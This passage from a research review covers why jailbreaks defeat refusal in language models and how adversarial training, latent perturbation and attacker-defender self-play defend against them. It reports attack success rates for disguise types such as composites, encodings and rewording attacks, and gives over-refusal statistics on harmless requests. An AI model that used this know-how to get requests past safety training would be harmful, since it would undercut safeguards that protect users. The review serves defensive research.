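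In reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, refusal can break down at the very end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning to about the level of well-aligned models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

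Part of the drop in the refusal score came from a small share of the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling the 3% of heads that most lowered this score brought attack success below 10%. This result is stronger evidence than the probe scores. The probe learned refusals from harmful requests and non-refusals from ordinary chat, so its score may partly reflect harmful subject matter rather than a tendency to refuse.

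Yin and colleagues then selected the 700 training examples, out of 40,000, on which the score dropped furthest. Fine-tuning on these cut the success rate of disguised requests from 19% to 6% on one model and from 38% to 6% on another. Training on all 40,000 brought the rates down to 2% and 1%. The 700 examples produced most of the gain, which makes sense if the models already represented the harm and mainly had to connect it to refusal.

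Models can also learn to refuse in response to harmless cues, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call "refusal triggers". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of harmful training requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, contains harmless phrases about creating a video. Before safety fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on the harmful originals and general harmless instructions, it refused 71%. Rewording the cleaned-up requests to be less like the originals lowered the refusal rate, to 45% for the least similar versions.

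A bookshop assistant trained to refuse "Who is the murderer in this novel?" might also refuse "Who is the narrator in this novel?" The detective's diary entry contains none of those words, so an assistant that relied on them would not refuse it. The experiment measured refusals of harmless requests, so we can only infer that the same reliance explains missed disguises. Another result gives that inference some support. When Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer the cleaned-up requests, it refused fewer harmless requests, but the success rate of harmful ones on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, so some of the earlier refusals may have depended on the harmless cues.

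### One shared mechanism or many

If every disguise defeats refusal in the same way, a repair for one could work for all. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shared mechanism using 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven open models. For each type, they averaged the difference between a model's activations on the disguised and plain versions of the same request. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the model's activations while it answered requests that had previously succeeded with other types of disguise.

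On the four models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, every jailbreak vector cut the average success rate to 14% or less, and many cut it to zero. Random vectors of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. The jailbreak vectors mostly pointed away from the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that the disguises hide harm from the model. When the researchers removed that component from the vectors, the success rate rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B, but only from 5% to 7% on MPT 7B. Disguises that lowered the harmfulness signal more also did not consistently work more often. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing this signal is central to most jailbreaks but not the only cause.

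Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded that different attacks rely on different mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On attack methods included in the training data, the probes were at least 70% accurate on every model and above 80% on three. On held-out methods, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe, and individual results often fell below chance. Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, was the only model on which every kind of probe averaged more than 70% on held-out methods.

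The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Ball and colleagues tested whether one intervention stops many disguises, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether the same signs predict success for every disguise. One intervention can stop attacks that work in different ways. Subtracting a jailbreak vector usually strengthens the harmfulness signal, and Ball and colleagues found that strengthening this signal makes models refuse even harmless questions. Their intervention might therefore restore refusal however a disguise had disabled it.

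Poor prediction doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate either. Kirch and colleagues accept that their probes may have missed shared features. A probe can also misjudge a new method because that method succeeds much more or less often than the ones the probe was trained on. Both findings can be true if disguises affect the model in different ways but many of them weaken the same signal. In that case, one repair could work against many disguises, even though a detector trained on familiar attacks may miss new ones.

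The kind of disguise probably also matters. Ball and colleagues left out two common encodings and all multi-turn attacks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that persona-style attacks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of a single model. They compared models rather than disguises within one model, but their results are consistent with natural-language disguises sharing a mechanism and encodings working through more specific ones.

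The two accounts predict different results from training on composite attacks, which combine several disguise techniques. If all the techniques work by weakening the same harmfulness signal, training that protects the signal against a few of them should also help against composites, though it might fail when several techniques together weaken the signal more than any did in training. If the techniques work through separate mechanisms, a composite needs only one technique that training has not covered, so developers would have to include every family of disguise. If only some techniques share a mechanism, training on composites should generalize well to new mixtures of natural-language techniques and poorly to mixtures that include an unfamiliar encoding.

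Neither study trained a model on composites. The closest evidence comes from Ball and colleagues, who tested three Llama models on a set of attacks that included one composite. A vector from a simpler technique cut average success across the attacks to between 0% and 18%. This favours the shared mechanism, but the test used at most 50 examples per model.

### Repairs aimed at the mechanism

If refusal depends on one direction, an obvious repair is to give the model several. Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal "fail-open", because the model answers when one part of the mechanism fails. Their fail-closed training aims to make it refuse anyway. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it from the activations and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then look for the direction the model uses now, remove both and train again, for ten rounds. At each round the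 activations become:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. The training data also include harmless requests, on which the method removes nothing and requires the model to stay close to its original behaviour.

Across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, six attacks, three of which adapted to each defended model, had an average success rate of 1.6%, compared with 28.4% without the defence. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised it to 97% in a version whose training had removed only the newest direction each time. None of the attacks suppressed all the active directions together, so the directions do seem to be redundant.

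The advantage over the best existing method, latent adversarial training, is less certain. That method, which perturbs activations during training, let 2.1% of attacks succeed, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). An attack that scrambles word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, while one that keeps rewording the request succeeded 3.0% of the time. A partly separate mechanism for encodings would produce such a gap, but one case is not enough to show that it exists. The defended models also answered 80% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 92%, even though training had included other requests from the same benchmark.

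Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the choice of ordinary training method changes how refusal works inside a model. They compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning, and preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They applied each method to three pre-trained models. The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the second is the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model refused.

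| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| Preference optimization | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety that does not reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted changes. No method achieved all three. Preference optimization resisted disguises best but refused about a third of the harmless requests. Training with reasoning made all three models compute refusal in a distinct way, but on Llama and Gemma, disguised requests still succeeded nearly as often as they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

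Whether targeted changes worked also depended on the model. Pushing the activations of a supervised fine-tuned Llama model towards refusal cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma's accuracy stayed about the same.

The comparison is not exact, because preference optimization used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The researchers also left out methods that generate new answers during training, such as the reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, and did not combine reasoning with preferences. Their results therefore show that these three methods fall short, but not how well a longer commercial training process would work.

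### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these measurements come from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, because outside researchers can inspect only models with public weights. Some of the findings may carry over to larger models. Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer more often between models with similar internal representations, and that making models more similar by training on harmless material alone increased transfer. A natural-language disguise that works on a small model could therefore also work on a frontier model with similar representations.

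Other evidence points to differences between models. GPT-4 was vulnerable to encoded requests in a way that GPT-3.5 Turbo was not, and better-aligned reasoning models largely did not show the late collapse of refusal. Nguyen and colleagues note that studies of whether internal mechanisms stay the same as models grow have only covered models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters, and the results are mixed. Experiments on small models can show that a failure is possible and how to look for it, but not how often a frontier model fails.

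When a disguise succeeds, developers of frontier models could use the same measurements to check whether their own model still represents the request as harmful. If it does, training has to connect that information to refusal, and a few hundred well-chosen examples might be enough. If it does not, the model first has to learn what the disguised request means, which probably takes training on a much wider range of disguises.

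## Experiments that train on fixed collections of disguised requests

Adversarial training is the most direct way to teach a model to refuse disguised requests. In the experiments below, researchers chose the kinds of attack before training started. Several teams reduced the success rate of held-out attacks to a few per cent, but some of those attacks closely resembled the training attacks, and several of the models began to refuse many harmless requests.

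### The objective and its inner search

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes an average loss over a set of prompts. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of { E[ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ, x′) ] + U(θ) }

θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, and N(x) is the set of disguised versions the attacker may choose from. L is large when the disguised version x′ makes a harmful answer likely and a safe answer unlikely. The inner maximum picks the disguise that works best against the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights until that disguise stops working. U is the loss on ordinary instructions, which discourages the model from losing its usefulness as it becomes safer. For the bookshop assistant, a trainer would look for the wording that most reliably gets it to reveal the murderer's name, train it to refuse that wording, and then look for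 the next one.

This objective is stricter than an average over fixed prompts, but only within N(x). A model could minimize it and still answer a request in a disguise outside that set.

The inner search is hard because text comes in whole tokens, so a program can't change a word slightly and see what happens, as it could with a number. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports that R2D2, a 2024 method that searches for suffixes during training, takes more than 100 hours of GPU time for a model with seven billion parameters. When a disguise rewrites the whole request, a person or a second language model has to write it.

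Researchers get around this in two ways. Some collect written attacks beforehand, which replaces the maximum with an average over a list. Others leave the text alone and change the numbers that represent it inside the model:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of log P(harmful answer | e(x) + δ)

The model converts each token of x into a list of numbers called an embedding. Here e(x) is the sequence of embeddings, and δ is a change to them of size at most ε. A program can find an effective δ quickly by following the gradient, but most changed embeddings match no real text, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type. A written collection contains attacks that users could type, but only those that somebody thought of.

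### Training on written composites

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other institutions, was an early large test of training on composites. The researchers looked for techniques in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept 16,854 flagged prompts that also drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They defined 35 techniques by hand from about 200 of these prompts, then had GPT-4 search all the prompts for these techniques and new ones. This produced about 105,000 instances, which they grouped by similarity into 5,688 clusters.

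The number of clusters depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as one, so it cannot be compared with the 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues gathered. The number of techniques per prompt is more informative. It averaged 6.3, compared with about two for prompts in three older public sets of safety training data. People who jailbroke chatbots on their own initiative were already combining several techniques in one prompt.

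The researchers then built WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It has 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless ones that resemble them, 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. A language model disguised harmful requests by rewriting each one with two to seven randomly chosen techniques, and filters discarded versions that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful purpose. The researchers paired each disguised harmful request with the refusal written for its plain version.

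To find out which parts of WildJailbreak mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different portions of it, plus 300,000 general instructions from which they had removed refusals. The table gives percentages, where lower means safer in the first three columns of results and less over-refusal in the last.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | New composites answered | Human-written jailbreaks answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
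|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training on plain requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but more than half of the composites still worked. Training on disguised requests protected well against the composites, but the model still answered a fifth of the plain requests. Only training on a mixture of the two protected against both. The model trained on the mixture lost little general ability, scoring slightly lower on one test of instruction-following and higher on another. Just 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but the researchers used up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones, to get above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests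 and answering harmless ones.

The 2,000 test composites were new prompts, but the same procedure generated them from the same pool of techniques. The 1.7% result is therefore evidence of generalization to new requests, new wordings and almost certainly new combinations, but not to new techniques. About one in seven of the human-written jailbreaks still worked. These were a harder test and came from a separate source, although the mined chats may contain similar templates because people share them widely.

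Later evidence suggests that part of what a model learns from WildJailbreak is specific to that style of prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how closely two models agree on which prompts break them. One comparison used two versions of the same pre-trained model, fine-tuned on different sets of safety data, only one of which included WildJailbreak's training examples. On human-written jailbreaks, the two versions agreed slightly more than pairs of separately pre-trained models that shared a recipe and safety data. On WildJailbreak prompts, their correlation was 0.46 lower than for those pairs. Training on the WildJailbreak examples apparently changed which WildJailbreak prompts succeeded but had little effect on which human-written jailbreaks did. The researchers added this split between prompt types after seeing the data, and the correlations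 don't show whether overall success rates changed.

Training on a wider collection of attacks seems to help. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) compared training on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples with training on a mixture that added three other kinds of attack. Training on the mixture produced stronger resistance to two attack methods that neither set contained. But one of those methods was not really a new kind of attack, since both it and one of the attacks in the mixture repeatedly reword a request.

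Some tests differ even less from the training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to give a disguised request the same refusal it gives the plain version. It trains on 100 harmful requests and tests on 100 others disguised in the same format. A good result would show that the refusals generalize to new topics, which matters less than generalizing to new disguises when an attacker can choose the disguise.

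### Perturbing the model instead of the text

Two methods from 2024 do not require a list of disguises. Latent adversarial training changes the activations in a model's middle layers until the model would comply with a harmful request, then trains it to refuse anyway. Circuit breakers redirect the activations that accompany harmful answers towards refusal.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) later found large gaps in both defences when they tested each on Llama 3 8B. An attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 15% of requests against latent adversarial training and 9% against circuit breakers, compared with 30% with no defence. Randomly altering the prompt many times never succeeded against latent adversarial training but succeeded on 56% of requests against circuit breakers. A third attack, which uses a different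 type of language model to generate natural-sounding prompts, succeeded on more than 90% against both. Coalson and Hong's average of 2.1% for latent adversarial training came from a different set of six attacks, so a low average can depend largely on the choice of attacks.

Perturbing the embeddings can also make a model's ordinary answers worse. Fu and Wang applied this method, known as continuous adversarial training, to six open models. The training data contained no text attacks, so the models had not been trained on any of the six kinds of attack in the test. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of the rewording attack fell from 56.0% to 12.2%. But the rate at which a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of an older OpenAI model also fell, from 91% to 16%.

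Fu and Wang's theory suggests that the damage can be reduced. Their bound on error under attack is smaller when the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, are neither very large nor very small. They therefore added a penalty on the spread of these values:

β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σᵢ is one singular value, σ̄ is their mean, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised Mistral's preference rate from 16% to 29% and Vicuna 7B's from 37% to 65%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 46% to 30%. The theory may be a useful guide, but it does not reliably predict the trade-off in real models.

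### MixAT: perturbed paraphrases

MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, combines the two workarounds. It starts from a written disguise and then perturbs the embeddings of that disguise, so that the search begins closer to a real attack. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer to avoid and a safe answer to give.
2. With probability one half, replace the requests with paraphrases that draw at random on 40 persuasion strategies. Otherwise, keep the plain wording.
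3. Convert the text to embeddings and search for the perturbation, within a fixed radius, that makes the harmful answer most likely.
4. Adjust the model so that, on the perturbed input, the harmful answer becomes less likely and the safe one more likely. Train on ordinary instructions as well to preserve usefulness.
5. Repeat for 300 steps, computing new perturbations against the model as it changes.

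Dékány and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure of success, which counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks on it works. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, and never on the same ones. The average success rate is 10%, but someone who tries all three succeeds on 30%.

The next table gives two percentages for each model. The first is the share of 40 harmful requests that succeeded when asked plainly or with at least one of six attacks. The second is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model refused.

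| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100.0 / 1.2 | 90.0 / 2.0 | 100.0 / 0.8 | 100.0 / 1.2 |
| Perturbations only | 67.5 / 50.0 | 82.5 / 51.6 | 92.5 / 47.6 | 82.5 / 58.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 / 6.0 | 70.0 / 15.6 | 85.0 / 28.4 | 100.0 / 8.0 |
| MixAT | 15.0 / 26.0 | 25.0 / 60.0 | 15.0 / 59.6 | 7.5 / 52.8 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 7.5 / 43.6 | 15.0 / 52.4 | 5.0 / 53.2 | not tested |

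Training on paraphrases or numerical perturbations alone did little against an attacker with several methods, but MixAT, which combines them, cut the attacker's success rate to between 7.5% and 25%. A variant called DualAT used paraphrases in some batches and perturbed plain requests in others, but never combined the two. At least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests with Zephyr and 37.5% with Llama after DualAT, compared with 15% and 25% after MixAT. Both models also refused more harmless requests after DualAT than after MixAT. This is some evidence that training on combinations adds something that training on the components separately does not, although one component is a numerical perturbation, not a disguise that a person could write.

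None of the test requests appeared in MixAT's training, but some of the attacks resembled the training data. The persuasive paraphrases used a technique from training, and two other attacks were similar because they repeatedly reword a request. Human-written templates and optimized suffixes were not used in training. After MixAT, the templates worked on at most 5% of requests and the suffixes on between 5% and 22.5%, so MixAT can protect against some techniques absent from its training. The main tests did not include encodings or deliberate combinations of several written techniques, so they do not show how MixAT would handle those.

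The figures are also imprecise. With 40 requests, each one changes the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%. Dékány and colleagues repeated some tests on more requests and found mostly the same ranking of methods.

Dékány and colleagues estimate that training with MixAT cost about $11 for Zephyr 7B and $53 for Qwen2.5 32B, compared with $192 for R2D2 on Zephyr. Adding suffix attacks to one tenth of the training data made the models more robust but raised the cost about eightfold, to $80 for Zephyr and $243 for Qwen2.5 14B.

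The fifth step of the algorithm was important. When Dékány and colleagues instead prepared all the attacks in advance against the original model, the share of requests with at least one successful attack roughly doubled, reaching 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. A fully fixed collection becomes outdated during training because the attacks that work on the model change as it is trained.

### Stronger attacks and broader perturbations in 2026

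Training Llama 3 8B using MixAT with suffixes kept the success rates of four attacks between 1% and 4%. But an attack by Hu and colleagues that uses generated prompts succeeded on 77% of requests, and on 75% with Qwen2.5 14B.

Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of attack. Some exploit quirks of one model, and searching for perturbations finds these well. Others are natural prompts that lead many models to harmful answers because the models learned from similar text. A small training set contains few such prompts, and searching near each one does not find the rest.

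Hu and colleagues' remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, the model generates prompts that might have led to it. For each kind of harm, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best, and perturbed the embeddings of those prompts during training. The share of requests with at least one successful attack fell to 36% on Llama and 18% on Qwen.

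This improvement is narrow because the attack that broke MixAT uses the same generator, so the test requests were new but came from a familiar kind of attack. On the other four attacks, the new method did about as well as MixAT. The experiment shows that a developer can repair a known weakness, but not whether the repair would help against a different kind of attack in the future.

In two further comparisons, variety helped, but only among prompts that would have worked as attacks. Training on 16 generated prompts for each kind of harm instead of one cut the success rate of the generator's attack from 54% to 22%. When the 16 prompts were the least effective ones instead of the most effective, the rate was 61%.

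Hu and colleagues also prove that the true risk and the risk on generated prompts differ by at most 2Md, where M is the largest possible loss and d is the average distance between the generator's prompts and natural ones. The bound is useful only if d is small, which they assume. It covers only prompts drawn from natural language, but an attacker can pick the most damaging prompt or write an unnatural one.

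Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tried to get variety without collecting disguises at all. Earlier latent methods perturb a model in one direction at a time, usually towards one fixed harmful answer. Chen and colleagues instead search for many perturbations at an early layer that have different effects at a later one. If c₁ to c_K are the average changes that the K perturbations cause at the later layer, the search maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix C:

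‖C‖* = sum of the singular values of [c₁, …, c_K]

This quantity is higher when the changes are larger and differ more in direction. For two changes of length 1, it is 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the perturbations while keeping its original answers to harmless ones.

The harmful training requests were all plain, so training included none of the seven attack techniques in the test. One of them hides the request in an encoding within a programming task. This attack scored 23.3 on a 0 to 100 harmfulness scale against the original Qwen2.5 7B, between 18.9 and 20.2 after training with four earlier methods, and 6.3 after training with the new one. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. By contrast, the earlier methods had already made translation into other languages much less effective as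 an attack. This is consistent with encodings working partly through their own mechanisms, which training in a single direction misses.

Variety appears to have caused the improvement. In a controlled comparison on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar perturbations protected the model as well as the full set of 512, and both did much better than a single one. Fine-tuning on the same refusals without perturbations gave the least protection, even though the model fitted the training data best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations stay close to each original request. Against an attack that searches through many rewordings, Qwen and Mistral still scored above 11.

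*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports similar transfer with a method that learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when training also included human-written jailbreaks and suffixes. Training on only the jailbreaks gave 98.3%, and training on only the suffixes gave 97.2%. Each version faced families of attack it had not trained on, though an average can hide poor results on one family.

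These results seem to conflict with WildJailbreak, where training on plain requests did little against composites. The outcomes probably differ because ordinary fine-tuning on plain requests can teach a model to recognize their wording, while methods that interfere with the model's internals can strengthen the link between its existing representation of harm and refusal. That stronger link would carry over to any disguise that leaves the harm recognizable to the model. The attacks also differed, so the comparison does not show how well internal methods would work against composites of six or seven techniques.

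### What resistance costs in refusals

To measure over-refusal, these experiments mostly use harmless requests from two benchmarks. XSTest has 250 that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Llama 2 refused to answer that question, which is about stopping a computer program. OR-Bench is a larger collection of borderline but harmless requests.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so frequent refusal does not indicate that a model is safe. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones. Airavata 7B, a model for Indian languages, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

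Adversarial training can still make a model less useful. Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison does not rule this out, because it covered models from different developers, some of whom train models better than others, and its benchmarks did not use jailbreak attacks. When the same models were measured before and after adversarial training, MixAT raised refusals of harmless requests from about 1% or 2% to more than half on three of four models. MixAT's changes are stored in a small add-on to the weights, so Dékány and colleagues could adjust their strength. Increasing it made attacks less successful and the model gradually less useful, and over-refusal became severe beyond the strength used in training.

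How much over-refusal increases depends on the method. On Llama 3 8B, four earlier latent methods raised it on OR-Bench from 10% to between 27% and 38%. Chen and colleagues' method raised it to only 19.5%, with similar or better resistance to most attacks. They trained on other harmless requests from the same benchmark, so the rate may be higher on unfamiliar requests.

Over-refusal is easier to measure than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every answer, and the judges' over-refusal rates for the 21 tested models correlated at 0.99. Their unsafe-answer rates correlated at only 0.36, mainly because they disagreed about answers that mixed a warning with some help. A reported increase in over-refusal may therefore be more trustworthy than the drop in attack success reported alongside it.

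Harmless look-alikes in the training data discourage the model from refusing because of the disguise alone. If every disguised example in training is harmful, the model can learn to refuse without examining the request inside. The disguise then becomes a refusal trigger of the kind Xue and colleagues found in plain requests. If half of the disguised examples are harmless, the disguise doesn't predict whether the model should refuse, so the model has to use the content.

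WildJailbreak shows both effects. When trained on only harmful examples, the model refused 54.4% of disguised harmless requests, and adding harmless examples cut this to 1.6%. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks also fell, from 36.7% to 14.0%. The harmless look-alikes may have improved robustness as well as usefulness, because a model that has learned to refuse one style of disguise is vulnerable when the style changes. However, the success rate of composites in the style seen in training rose slightly, from 0.2% to 1.7%.

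Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data worked less well in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, each on the disguised requests that most often drew harmful answers from it. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% for one model and 20.1% for the other to 1–3%, but refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Adding one harmless look-alike for every harmful request lowered these refusals to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller, but raised attack success by two to six percentage points. The original WildJailbreak experiment may have balanced safety and over-refusal better partly because it had 100,000 harmless examples, or because its test prompts were in the same style as its training prompts.

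The harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench are mostly plain, so these benchmarks do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests written as fiction, code or role play. A model trained with MixAT or a latent method might refuse these even more often than plain ones, and novelists, programmers and teachers use such formats every day.

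## Experiments in which attacker and defender models train together

A fixed collection of disguised requests becomes outdated as a model learns to refuse them. MixAT's perturbations change as the model changes, but they are not written disguises. Several teams have trained a language model to keep writing new disguises.

The attacker model learns to disguise harmful requests through reinforcement learning. It rewrites a request, a defender model answers, and the attacker gets a reward if the answer is harmful, which makes similar rewrites more likely. If the defender is learning at the same time, it soon refuses those rewrites, so the attacker stops getting rewards for them and has to find new ones. Nobody has to think of the disguises in advance, but the attacker can only discover those it is able to write.

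### One training round

In Self-RedTeam, a method that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced, one model plays both roles. A round has four steps:

1. The model receives a plain request from WildJailbreak and instructions to act as the attacker. It rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless request to look dangerous.
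2. The same model, now with instructions to act as the defender, sees only the rewritten request and answers it. In each role the model first reasons in private, and the other role never sees that reasoning.
3. WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters, judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The training algorithm turns these judgements into rewards and updates the model's weights for both roles.

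In the bookshop, the attacker might turn "Who is the murderer?" into a request for the detective's diary entry. It might also make a harmless question about the first chapter sound like an attempt to learn the ending. The defender has to treat the two differently. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest reach the defender unchanged.

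The defender's main reward is:

R = ± h ± f

The first sign is positive if the answer is harmless. The second is positive if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. The attacker receives −R, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Both roles also get a reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets another if WildGuard puts the rewritten request in the same class as the original.

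That last reward discourages the attacker from winning by changing the subject, but it also limits what the defender can learn. If WildGuard classifies a disguised harmful request as harmless, the attacker loses the reward for a faithful rewrite, and the defender loses reward if it refuses. Training therefore favours disguises that a fairly small classifier can still recognise as harmful.

### What Self-RedTeam gained

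Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on only the plain requests in WildJailbreak, then tested them on its composites, so the disguises in the test were new. On Llama 3.1 8B, the composites' success rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. On three Qwen2.5 models it fell from 74–87% to 37–54%, with the lowest rate on the largest model. These four models refused at most 6.4% of disguised harmless requests. The fifth model, a version of Llama with its refusal behaviour removed, refused 19.4% of such requests after training. The composites' success rate on it fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, so the game can rebuild much of a missing safeguard.

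In the original WildJailbreak experiment, a model trained on such composites answered only 1.7% of new ones. The experiments used different base models and judges, but the gap suggests that a model can resist a style of disguise much more easily after training on examples of it than by generalizing from self-generated attacks.

Liu and colleagues also compared the attacks' embeddings and found that Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into the 35 techniques from the WildJailbreak project. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same technique in 86.3% of its attacks, while no technique accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. The effective number of techniques, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the other attacker.

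A defender that keeps learning evidently stops the attacker from repeating one technique. Still, 4.6 is a small fraction of 35, and these figures measure variety across attacks, not how many techniques the attacker combined in a single request.

Adding ordinary instruction data and private reasoning to the training kept the models useful. Without the instruction data, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the data, it was 38.1%. Private reasoning mattered most for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 47% of disguised harmless requests when trained without it.

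### The guarantee at a Nash equilibrium

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about an idealized version of the game:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[ r(attack, answer) ]

The reward r is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with 0 for a plain refusal. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. By the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every possible attack safely.

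The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at an equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe answer to some request. The attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. Since the attacker cannot improve its strategy at an equilibrium, the defender's reward must already be −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

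"Safe" here means whatever the reward model labels as safe. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

The guarantee also holds only on average because language models choose their answers partly at random, as Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *MAGIC*. Suppose the defender answers one harmful request unsafely 40% of the time and gives an ideal safe answer otherwise. Its average reward on that request is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. This is above zero, so the pair can still be an equilibrium if the attacker has no reason to send that request.

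Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker never sends. Moving probability from an unsafe answer to a refusal always raises the reward, so such a defender never gives an unsafe answer. An ordinary language model gives every possible answer some probability, so it can only approach this standard.

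### The objection to self-play

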